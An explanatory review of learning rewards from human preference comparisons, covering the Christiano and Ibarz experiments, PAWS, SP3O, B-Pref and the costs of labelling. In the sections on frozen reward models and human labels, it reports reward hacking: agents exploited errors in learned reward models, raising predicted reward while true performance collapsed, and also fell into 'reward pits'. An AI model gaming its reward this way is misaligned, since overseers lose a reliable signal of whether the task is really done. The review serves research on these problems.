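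When Knox and colleagues looked only at pairs with the same difference in summed rewards, the answers still depended on how much each clip had improved or worsened the vehicle's prospects, as the regret theory predicts. They also measured how well each theory predicted the answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as in training. Random guessing gave an average loss of 0.69, sums of rewards 0.62, and regret 0.57. A loss of 0.62 means giving people's actual answers a probability of roughly 54%, and a loss of 0.57 roughly 57%, so even regret left most of their choices unexplained.

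With about 18 to 90 preferences, reward models based on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those based on sums. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected part of the data to help the sum-based method, which did worse than random driving without it. Regret also has the theoretical advantage that even error-free answers identify the best policy, because an evaluator who judges by regret prefers accepting the gamble to refusing it exactly when the gamble is worth taking, whatever its outcome.

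Regret is harder to compute because it depends on how well a perfect agent would do under the learned reward, which changes throughout training. Knox and colleagues approximated the perfect agent's performance using a set of policies prepared in advance and a reward that was a weighted sum of a few features. This works on a small grid, but it is much harder to do for a robot with dozens of joints and a neural network as its reward model.

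*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge clips by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judged by total reward. A clip's regret is the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best action at each step. The model therefore learns each action's shortfall, as a negative number, in place of a reward. In principle, an agent in the same environment can still do well with these scores, since the best action scores zero and every other action scores less. But the shortfalls depend on what is possible in that environment. If a door that was locked during training is later open, the old scores may steer the agent away from the new best route, while a reward for reaching the goal would still be correct.

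### When evaluators are wrong about the future

The regret theory also assumes that evaluators know the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people often don't know this, and that one reason to build AI systems is to make good decisions where people can't.

In one example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it moving left, with a penalty of 1, and another shows it getting closer to the treasure, with a penalty of 2. An evaluator who wrongly believes that the left edge wraps round to the right will prefer the first clip. Software that assumes evaluators judge clips by regret, and correctly models the left side as a dead end, can account for this choice only by assigning a large reward there, so the evaluator's mistake about the grid leads to an error in the inferred reward.

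Marklund and Van Roy propose to score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

score = (sum of rewards in the clip) + V(final situation)

V is the evaluator's estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The software learns the rewards and V together, and can tell them apart because it adds up rewards over every step of a clip but counts V only for the final situation. The evaluator's mistaken optimism about the left edge becomes part of V, and the agent trains only on the rewards. In chess, the same separation would let an evaluator favour clips in which the opponent loses a queen without teaching the agent that capturing queens is the aim.

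Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned rewards rank complete futures correctly if people choose between clips by imagining how each would continue, and if they expect a clip's effect on the future to fade. In computational experiments, they also recovered the reward from choices based on false beliefs. Their evidence that real people think this way is weaker. They cite an observation by Christiano and colleagues that learned rewards seem to anticipate later ones. But that observation was about robots trained with 1,400 synthetic labels. The program that produced the labels counted only what happened within each clip, so the anticipation can't have come from anyone's beliefs about the future. The contractors who judged the driving game Enduro fit the theory better, since they tended to favour any progress towards passing a car.

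### Training people to fit the formula

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried training people, rewording the question, and showing groups of about 40 people each path's summed reward or regret beside it. Nobody told these groups to use the number, but their answers moved significantly towards whichever one they saw. Developers can't use this last method in practice, because anyone who could calculate the numbers would already have the true reward.

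Answers that fitted a formula more closely didn't always produce a better reward model. People trained to add up rewards gave answers that fitted the sum-based formula much better than an untrained group's did, but the reward models learned from those answers with that formula were comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happened because sums don't fully determine the reward function. People trained to judge by regret gave answers that fitted the regret-based formula better and also produced better reward models.

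Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended and what it had earned on the way. Instead, people's answers shifted significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Each group had only ten people, so these results are better evidence that the choice of question matters than of which question to use.

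### Learning from whole clips

Two papers from 2026 criticise the step-by-step rewards themselves. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues point out in *PAWS* that the network learns to rank whole clips, but the agent then relies on its output for single steps. A five-step clip with a total reward of 5 might have earned 1 at each step, or 5 at the first step and 0 afterwards. Both versions predict the same answers from evaluators, but the agent's reward for the second step is 1 in the first version and 0 in the other.

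Their method still fits a network to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, although the network predicts the advantage of each action instead of its reward. The difference comes when the policy learns. The software gives each clip a weight of

w = exp(A / λ)

where A is the clip's total predicted advantage. It then trains the policy to imitate every action in the clip in proportion to w. A small λ concentrates the training on the few best clips, and a large one spreads it over all of them. In the main tests, the software set λ so that about a tenth of the data effectively counted.

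Taranovic and colleagues tested this with 64-step clips on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door. To isolate the effect of weighting whole clips, they also trained policies on the predicted advantages of single steps. The table gives the average success rates for a simple network and for a transformer, which can take the whole clip into account.

| Network | Comparisons | Weights from whole clips | Weights from single steps |
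|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50 | 51% | 40% |
| Simple | 500 | 78% | 67% |
| Transformer | 50 | 52% | 44% |
| Transformer | 500 | 78% | 63% |

The best competing method reached 73.5% with 500 comparisons. When the researchers kept the same transformer but trained the policy on shorter pieces, success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 64.3% with 8. The rank correlation between the policy's ranking of clips and an expert's was 0.22 with whole-clip weights and 0.05 with single-step weights, so even the better method matched the expert's ranking only loosely.

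Ten people then supplied 50 comparisons each for two of the tasks. In the door-opening task, the simple version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time and its best competitor 77%. In the button-pressing task, the better version of PAWS and its best competitor were two percentage points apart, well within the margin of error.

The test data suited PAWS because it came from four policies of different skill. A clip therefore tended to be good or bad throughout, and giving all its steps the same weight did little harm. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when good and bad actions alternate within a clip. The policies in their tests also learned from a fixed set of recordings, whereas the agent in Christiano and colleagues' method adds up the predicted rewards over a long run, so a reward credited to the wrong step of a clip often still counts towards the right total. The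 PAWS results are therefore strong evidence against training a policy on the scores of isolated steps, but they don't show how much the same problem affects the original method.

Assmus and colleagues do not use a reward model in SP3O. They argue that a reward model takes extra memory and computation, can overfit, and becomes less reliable as the agent's behaviour moves away from the clips people judged. They also prefer their own account of how people judge clips to the regret theory, because guessing how the current agent will carry on is easier for evaluators than knowing the best possible behaviour.

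SP3O shows evaluators the same pair of clips many times and estimates P from the share of answers that favour the first. It then inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much better that clip is. If 35 of 50 answers favour it, the estimate is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The algorithm makes all the actions in the first clip more likely in proportion to this number, or less likely if the number is negative, and limits how far a single update can change the policy. Like PAWS, it does not need to assign credit to individual steps.

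Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that use no reward model, on three simulated robots. Those three methods compare whole runs, and most of them did worse as the runs grew longer, while SP3O improved on two robots and stayed about the same on the third. On the longest runs, SP3O beat every competitor on each robot with at least one of its three clip lengths. The researchers also trained a language model to produce less toxic text. On short texts, SP3O did better than one competitor and about as well as the other, and its results relative to both improved as the texts grew longer.

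None of these competing methods learned a reward model, so the experiments don't show that SP3O is better than methods that do. The simulated evaluator also had an unrealistic advantage on the robot tasks, because its "forecast" was the reward the agent actually earned in the rest of the run.

The number of questions SP3O requires is a bigger obstacle. For runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 50 steps, the published settings give 900 pairs of clips per update. With 50 answers for each pair and 100 updates, training one policy would take 4.5 million answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained most of their simulated robots with 700. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest that a network trained to predict people's preferences could supply some of the answers, but note that it might bring back the problems of a reward model.

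## Training the agent while people label, and what the experiments found

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like the clips that people have compared, and an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the agent and the reward model together, in a loop of three processes. In the first, the agent acts and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts. The second cuts clips from the agent's recent trajectories and sends pairs of them to evaluators. The third refits the reward model as the answers come in and passes the new version to the agent. The processes run at the same time, so the agent keeps training while evaluators compare clips.

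At first the agent acts at random, and the clips show little but flailing. A quarter of all the comparisons for the robots came from this stage, and 500 of those for each Atari game. On Atari, the researchers also trained the reward model on these answers before the agent began to learn, because an agent that follows an untrained model may settle into a bad policy for good. After that, the questions came less and less often. For the robots, the rate of labelling after T steps was proportional to

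2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The rate of questions falls to half its starting value after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. The early questions make the reward model useful quickly, and the later ones let it keep up as the agent's behaviour changes. The Atari software also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, which gave recent behaviour more weight.

The agent has to learn from a reward that keeps changing, so Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that work fairly well under those conditions. For the robots, they also added a small bonus for varied actions so that the agent would keep exploring.

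### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known true reward, which they used to score the agents but did not give to those learning from labels. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels came close to agents trained on the true reward. Training was less stable with a learned reward, though the average results were comparable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

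Human labels were between half as useful as synthetic ones and equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which did significantly better with human labels. The instructions told contractors to prioritise standing upright, which turned out to help the robot learn to run. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. The researchers who wrote the instructions therefore contributed at least as much to the gain on Ant as the contractors who followed them.

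Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other results are averages over five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary quite a lot between runs, so a small gap between human and synthetic labels on any one task could be due to chance. Because time was short, one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robots, Reacher and Cheetah. Progress on Hopper was uneven because one contractor did not keep to the schedule.

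The seven Atari games were harder. With synthetic labels, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and 3,300 labels were enough. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually reached a similar level, but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never matched it. The researchers also collected 5,500 human labels per game. On most games, agents trained on these did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. The contractors made mistakes, sometimes disagreed with each other, and worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate their labels in a few stages of the agent's progress.

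Qbert and Enduro departed most from this pattern. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. In Enduro, it scored higher than agents trained on synthetic labels or by ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it seldom earns the points that would teach it to overtake. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, so the agent had something to learn from much earlier. But the reinforcement learning baseline was weak on this game, and Christiano and colleagues note that an older algorithm, DQN, reaches similar scores from the game's points alone.

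The method is meant for goals without a score, and in 2017 the researchers demonstrated it on three of these. They used 900 labels to teach the backflip, 800 to teach a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars. The Enduro agent had trouble when the background changed. The researchers gave all the labels themselves and judged the results from videos. The demonstrations show that someone who knows the method well can teach a new behaviour in about an hour, but not how well a contractor would do.

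### Why labels must keep arriving

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the beginning. The reward model then learned only from the clumsy play of an untrained agent, and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The labels in this test were synthetic and contained no errors, so the failure came entirely from when they were collected.

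Later labels prevent this because they cover the agent's current behaviour. Once the agent starts to play endless volleys, evaluators see them in the clips and can prefer clips in which the agent scores. The reward model then changes, and endless volleys no longer earn the most predicted reward.

The exact pace of labelling seems to matter less, as long as labels keep arriving. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared three schedules with the same total number of synthetic labels: one with a constant rate, one that started at twice that rate and slowed down, and one that started at half that rate and sped up. On most of the robot tasks, neither changing schedule did much better than the constant one.

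### Adding demonstrations

Labels can only steer an agent towards good behaviour it has come across. In some games, an agent that explores at random almost never does anything worth preferring, so nearly every pair of clips is a tie. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added demonstrations to address this. They used nine games, six from the 2017 study and three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) chosen because they are so hard to explore.

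An expert game tester first recorded between three and nine rounds of each game. The agent learned to imitate these recordings, and evaluators compared 500 pairs of clips of the imitating agent. Training then ran for 500 iterations of 100,000 steps each, and evaluators labelled new clips along the way. Full runs used 6,800 labels, and others used a half, a quarter or a sixth of that. In some runs the software also generated labels automatically by pairing clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

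In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained only on comparisons made no progress, however many comparisons they had. Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where comparisons made performance much worse unless the software added its free labels. The table shows average scores for agents trained with demonstrations, free labels and the full budget of synthetic comparisons. It also gives the expert's scores and those of agents trained with the same demonstrations and the game's true score.

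| Game | Expert | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

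Training on the learned reward gave better results than training on the true score in Pong and Private Eye, and worse results in the other seven games. The comparison favours the true score, because the labels covered less than 1% of what the agent did. Ibarz and colleagues call their results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, but the human standard in Pong was low, as the expert lost by 8 points on average.

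The agent scored very low on Seaquest because it never learned to bring its submarine up for air, which the game requires. As in 2017, the researchers had replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, and the agent gained more from the extra time spent shooting than it lost to the penalty. The comparisons only rank clips, so they also failed to convey how many more points the game gives for bringing rescued divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

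The choice of learning algorithm also matters. Ibarz and colleagues used a version of DQN, while the 2017 study used a policy gradient algorithm. Without demonstrations and with a similar number of synthetic labels, the DQN agents scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the policy gradient agents had scored 0. In Beamrider, the DQN agents scored 3,000 and the policy gradient agents 10,000. Some of the apparent success or failure of the labels therefore reflects how well the algorithm suits the game.

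### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

A reward model that captured what people want should be able to train any number of new agents without further labelling. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the most successful run on each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though training should be easier when the reward is good from the start and no longer changes.

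In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising during training while the game score collapsed. The agents had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. One weakness was that the models were roughly right about how much reward a long stretch of play deserved but less accurate about exactly when it was due, and an agent could exploit a reward that came at the wrong time.

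The agent also found loopholes in the reward model while people or programs were still labelling. Its score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. But new labels then corrected the reward model, and Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the model was frozen. New labels can correct the model only if evaluators can tell from a clip that the behaviour is bad, which is usually easy in an Atari game.

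McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the problem more closely on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained an agent and a reward model together, using 2,000 synthetic comparisons, and varied only the length of the agent's training, from 1 million to 8 million steps. They repeated this ten times for each length, then froze each reward model and trained five new agents on it.

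Training the first agent for longer improved its performance, but new agents trained with the resulting reward model did worse. McKinney and colleagues think this is because of the clips used to train the reward model. When the first agent had 8 million steps, it soon ran well, so most of the clips that the program compared showed good running. The reward model therefore learned little about how a new agent, which starts out flailing, could progress to a decent run. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good running.

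A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents rarely left that room, so the reward model had hardly any data about the outer one, and a neural network can give very high rewards to places it has no data on. Some new agents trained on a single network did much better than the first agent, but almost as many earned almost no reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, which reduces these mistaken high rewards, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

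These environments are simple, and in another small grid, longer practice did not harm the new agents. Still, the results change how one should read the 2017 experiments, because Christiano and colleagues scored the agent that had learned alongside the reward model. A good score for that agent does not show that the reward model is good. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method which fails this test has at most learned a policy, with the reward model as a helpful aid. That may be enough for someone who only wants a robot that runs, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to reuse the reward model with a better algorithm or treat it as a record of what people want.

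### Where people did worse than a program

Ibarz and colleagues also ran their method with labels from human contractors. In most games, these did about as well as synthetic labels. They were better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Labelling mistakes explain only part of this. The contractors chose the wrong clip in 5 to 10% of cases. When the researchers added mistakes at that rate to synthetic labels, performance hardly fell in most games, although it did in Montezuma's Revenge.

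The larger problem was that the contractors rewarded things the game does not. In Pong and Breakout they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The agents learned that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous underground maze, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying. The agent became passive. Penalizing death is reasonable, so a low score there partly reflects a different goal, but nobody would have wanted an agent that hardly moves.

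The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating the promising-looking moves without making progress. They had expected the preference to help in the games where exploration is hard. A person who prefers a clip of the agent walking towards a door wants it to go through the door, but the reward model learns that walking towards the door is good in itself, so the agent can collect that reward repeatedly.

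Rewarding progress had helped in Enduro in 2017, when contractors gave credit for getting closer to passing a car. The difference may be that an agent that keeps closing in on other cars will eventually overtake some, whereas an agent can keep approaching a door without ever reaching it. In both studies, contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip.

The size of the human disadvantage is uncertain, partly because each human result again comes from a single run. People also labelled only about every six hours, or once in twelve rounds of training, while the program labelled after every round. An agent trained on human labels therefore had much longer to exploit a loophole before anyone could penalise it.

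### Programs in place of people

Later methods get more out of their labels than the Atari and robot experiments of 2017 and 2018 did. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, tested theirs on sixteen simulated control tasks with 2,000 comparisons each. Their agent learns from recordings of undirected exploration. Before any comparison, it builds a compact description of where each action tends to lead, so the comparisons are needed only to identify which of those outcomes are wanted. The tasks have a top score of about 1,000, and the agent exceeded 900 on seven of them. With a four-legged robot it averaged 847, compared with 631 for the best earlier method in the test. With a two-legged walker it averaged 763, compared with 254. It failed to steer a point to one corner of a square, scoring 6, because the recorded exploration rarely reached that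 corner.

Other researchers want to avoid training a new reward model for every task. *Robometer* (2026) uses a single model to estimate, frame by frame, how far a robot has got through its task, from video of many robots and tasks. The model also trains on comparisons, learning to tell which of two whole runs did the task better.

Yang and colleagues used synthetic labels in their sixteen control tasks, as much of the field does. A program generates these labels instantly and at no cost from the task's true reward, which the researcher can also use to check the result. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their method with people other than the researchers themselves.

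Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to make such programs more like people. It is a benchmark with two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm. Its simplest simulated evaluator always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, and five others each depart from this in one way. One chooses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. Another picks the wrong clip 10% of the time. A third declines to answer when both clips are poor, and a fourth calls a tie when the totals are close. The last is short-sighted and gives less weight to the early part of a clip. It scores a clip of H steps as

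score = Σ 0.9^(H − t) × r(t)

where r(t) is the true reward at step t. A reward earned 20 steps before the end counts for only about 12% of its value.

Lee and colleagues ran both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method with these evaluators. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores on its own, so that the first clips are more varied, and the software recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most of the tests. Both methods worked fairly well when the evaluator skipped questions or declared ties, and on the four-legged robot these responses were more useful than a definite choice on every question. When the evaluator sometimes picked the wrong clip, both methods often did badly.

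Researchers have since made methods more tolerant of such mistakes. The performance of Yang and colleagues' agents declined only gradually as the share of reversed answers rose to 20%. But B-Pref's wrong answers are random, and random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. The Pong contractors who valued hitting the ball made the same error repeatedly, so more of their labels would only have reinforced it. None of B-Pref's simulated evaluators has a goal that differs from the true reward in this way. Researchers still commonly use B-Pref's errors to represent human ones, as in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026). *SPEAR* (2026) criticizes many systems and benchmarks for still assuming a perfect evaluator, which it calls unrealistic.

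### The same tests with human labels

Several groups have trained agents twice on the same recordings, once with labels from a program and once with labels from people. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), agents trained on crowd workers' labels performed comparably to those trained on the program's labels in most environments.

Human labels can still cause trouble on particular tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) developed its method entirely on synthetic labels, and the method did poorly on some tasks with labels from crowd workers. The paper suggests this happened because the workers wanted different things, while the method assumes a single evaluator.

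Synthetic labels, which a program produces, do not always give better results than human ones. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), older methods did better with synthetic labels on some easy walking tasks. But in a maze, a person correctly preferred the clip of the robot heading the right way, while the program, which only added up rewards, chose wrongly. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with synthetic labels than with human ones, and two others did about the same with either. Researchers who compare methods using synthetic labels can therefore pick the wrong one for use with human labels.

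Yang and colleagues also used human labels to train agents to turn a pen with a robot hand. The agents scored 70 on one set of recordings, against 76 for the best competing method, and 89 on the other, against 75.

However, a good score on fixed recordings is only weak evidence that the labels were good. An agent that learns from recordings of competent behaviour and stays close to them can do well even when its reward is wrong. Yang and colleagues chose different recordings for their main tests to avoid this problem. The same problem may have narrowed the gap between human and synthetic labels in other studies that used the standard recordings.

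Experiments on fixed recordings are also limited as evidence because the agent cannot try out new behaviour during training, so it has little chance to discover what evaluators wrongly reward. Recent tests in which people label while the agent learns are small. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers gave a total of 400 labels while a robot arm learned to open a window. PEBBLE performed poorly with so few labels, and an agent that also started from a rough hand-written reward learned faster. The experiment had no matching run with 400 synthetic labels, so it can't separate the effect of human judgment from the effect of having few labels. The 2018 Atari experiments are still more informative than most later work about what happens when an agent can adapt to people's mistakes.

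## What human labels cost, and why complex tasks cost more

When no program knows the true reward, developers have to pay people for labels:

labour cost = number of labels × time per label × hourly wage

They also have to train the evaluators, check their work and wait for the labels, which the formula leaves out.

### The price of an Atari agent

Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people judged at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps for which the agent trained.

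Evaluators took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels take about five hours of work, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage. That comes to 3.6 seconds and less than one cent per label. They estimate that computing cost about $25 per agent, since training took about a day on a machine that rented for $700 a month.

Without a reward model, people would have to judge everything the agent does. The 50 million steps make up 2 million clips, so using each clip in one comparison would take a million comparisons. At the same speed, that would take 1,000 hours and cost about $7,200 for a single agent. Simply watching all of the agent's play would take roughly 930 hours.

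Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as labour. Even free labels would have reduced the total only from $61 to $25. But this conclusion depends on the low price of each label. The label cost of $36 covers only the evaluators' time in one run, not the researchers' work on the instructions and the labelling software.

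The Atari study of 2018 had similar costs. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, so their full budget of 6,800 labels would take about nine hours per game. At the minimum wage, this would cost about $66.

### How much information a label carries

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both answers are equally likely. The 5,500 choices for an Atari game therefore carry at most 5,500 bits, about enough to store 690 characters of plain text. Allowing ties raises the limit to about 1.6 bits per label, which is reached only when all three answers are equally likely.

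Most labels carry less than this. If the reward model gives a probability of p that the evaluator will choose the first clip, and that probability is accurate, the expected information in the answer is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A label provides an average of 1 bit of information when the reward model gives one clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, 0.47 bits when that probability is 0.9, and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. As the reward model improves, it can predict more of the answers, so a label on a typical pair adds less information but costs the same.

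Mistakes reduce the information further. If an evaluator picks the wrong clip at random with probability e, each answer carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the binary entropy function. At the contractors' error rate of 5 to 10% in the 2018 study, the limit is between 0.53 and 0.71 bits per answer, so an evaluator giving 750 labels an hour could provide at most about 400 to 540 bits an hour. This fits the estimate by Ibarz and colleagues of "only a few hundred bits per hour per human".

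Comparisons are an especially slow way to teach a reward model how much better one clip is than another. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 points gets the same label when it loses to a clip worth 11 as when it loses to a clip worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if other comparisons happen to include clips with values in between. In their experiments, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

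A choice between two options provides at most one bit, however long the task is. An expert who studies two reports for an hour and then picks one provides at most one bit in that hour, while an Atari contractor provides several hundred. Asking the expert for reasons or for separate verdicts on several qualities can make up some of the difference.

### Why complex tasks take longer to judge

In Pong, a clip of less than two seconds can show the agent winning a point. With more complex work, the result often comes later or takes effort to find. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems do what people intend, describes summarising books, writing complex code and predicting the weather as hard to evaluate. To judge a summary properly, the evaluator has to know the book. Code may fail only on unusual inputs, and nobody can check a forecast until the weather arrives. An evaluator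 who can't wait for the result has to predict it, which takes longer than seeing it and leaves more room for error.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how long experts need to judge professional work in 44 occupations. Graders who work in the relevant occupation read a request and any attached files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by human professionals and some by AI models. On the 220 published tasks, a comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first review of a task took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86 at median US wages. Later reviews of the same task were probably quicker because the grader had already read the files.

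Doing one of these tasks from scratch took a professional 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Judging the work was faster, but less than four times as fast. A first review cost about 12,000 times as much as an Atari label, mainly because it took about 1,800 times as long. Expertise explains only a small part of the difference, since the wage was less than seven times as high (about $47 an hour against $7.25).

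Evaluators spend much of their time reading. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), skilled evaluators spent about 500 hours checking research reports and complete records of coding agents' work against lists of requirements. Their time was worth $24,500 at $49 an hour. The paper attributes this cost partly to how long and dense the reports were. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts needed 68 minutes per case to compare two plans for testing an AI agent, along with the code for each plan. They also had to read the agent's code and records of what it had done.

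Even after all this reading, two expert graders in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. Suppose that one piece of work really is better, that every grader picks a winner, and that graders make mistakes independently. Agreement of 71% then means that each grader is right about 82% of the time. Using the majority verdict of three graders would triple the labour and cut the error rate from about 18% to 8%. But the graders also considered style and appearance, and if they disagree because they value different things, extra votes can't show which of them is right.

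An invented case shows what this does to the cost of training. Suppose that an agent writes technical reports, that an expert needs an hour to judge each output, and that the expert earns $50 an hour. With 5,000 labels, as in the Atari estimate, the labour would cost

5,000 × 1 hour × $50 = $250,000

and would keep one full-time expert busy for about two and a half years. The $36 that paid for the Atari labels would not buy a single one. Halving the number of labels would save $125,000, whereas for an Atari agent it would save $18, so the argument about diminishing returns no longer applies. A real task of this kind might need far more or far fewer than 5,000 labels.

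### Recent prices and pay

Simple judgments are still cheap. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled 5,000 items for $416 in total, mostly to train a detector of hate speech in TikTok comments. That is about 8 cents per label, which pays for about 25 seconds of work at the rate of £9 an hour.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) estimates that each human comparison of two answers from a language model cost $0.10 to $0.70. A comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. The longest took 30 times as long as the shortest, but the highest price was only seven times the lowest, so the price can't simply be the time multiplied by a fixed wage. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the whole effort lasted about nine months.

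Several features of the project kept these prices down. Annotators first worked on pairs with a fairly clear answer, and discarded a pair if they couldn't tell which answer was better. They could use search engines and language models to check facts and code, but had to make the final judgment themselves. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. A team that needs labels on contentious questions, or has to hire experts, will probably pay more. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that comparisons for an older collection of conversations cost $1.30 to $1.55 each.

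| What people judged | Time per judgment | Labour cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Two Atari clips | 3.6 seconds | $0.007 |
| One short comment | about 25 seconds | $0.08 |
| Two answers from a language model | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Professional work, on first review | 109 minutes | $86 |

The last row uses median wages, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that these probably understate what such experienced people could charge. Pay for this kind of work varies widely. According to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a page based on listings from job sites, people who train AI models earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026, and the top tenth earned $100 or more. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, offered professionals such as doctors, lawyers and financial analysts $50 to $140 an hour in a job advertisement titled *Expert Model Trainer*.

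Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's website claimed that it paid an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day, which would buy roughly 23,000 hours of work. At $86 an hour, the 109-minute review in the table would cost $156. The $86 and $2 million figures come from Mercor, which has an interest in attracting applicants, and they cover only workers' pay. AI companies also have to pay the recruiter.

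Demand for such work has grown quickly. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, is now earning revenue from AI training at a rate of almost $1 billion a year, up from $550 million. The industry's contractors include lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who grade AI models' answers.

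In the Atari experiments, labour and computing cost similar amounts. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data probably costs more than computing for the most advanced language models. They point to Scale AI, a data company that had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. But revenue is only a rough guide to the price of comparisons, because AI companies also pay people to write questions, example answers and difficult test problems.

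### Training, checking and delay

The Atari contractors needed little training. Christiano and colleagues gave them the written guide and asked them only to play each game for five minutes before judging it. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, each expert had a two-hour training session with five practice cases, followed by a round of calibration. Judging 40 cases at 68 minutes each takes about 45 hours, so the training session added only about 4% to that time.

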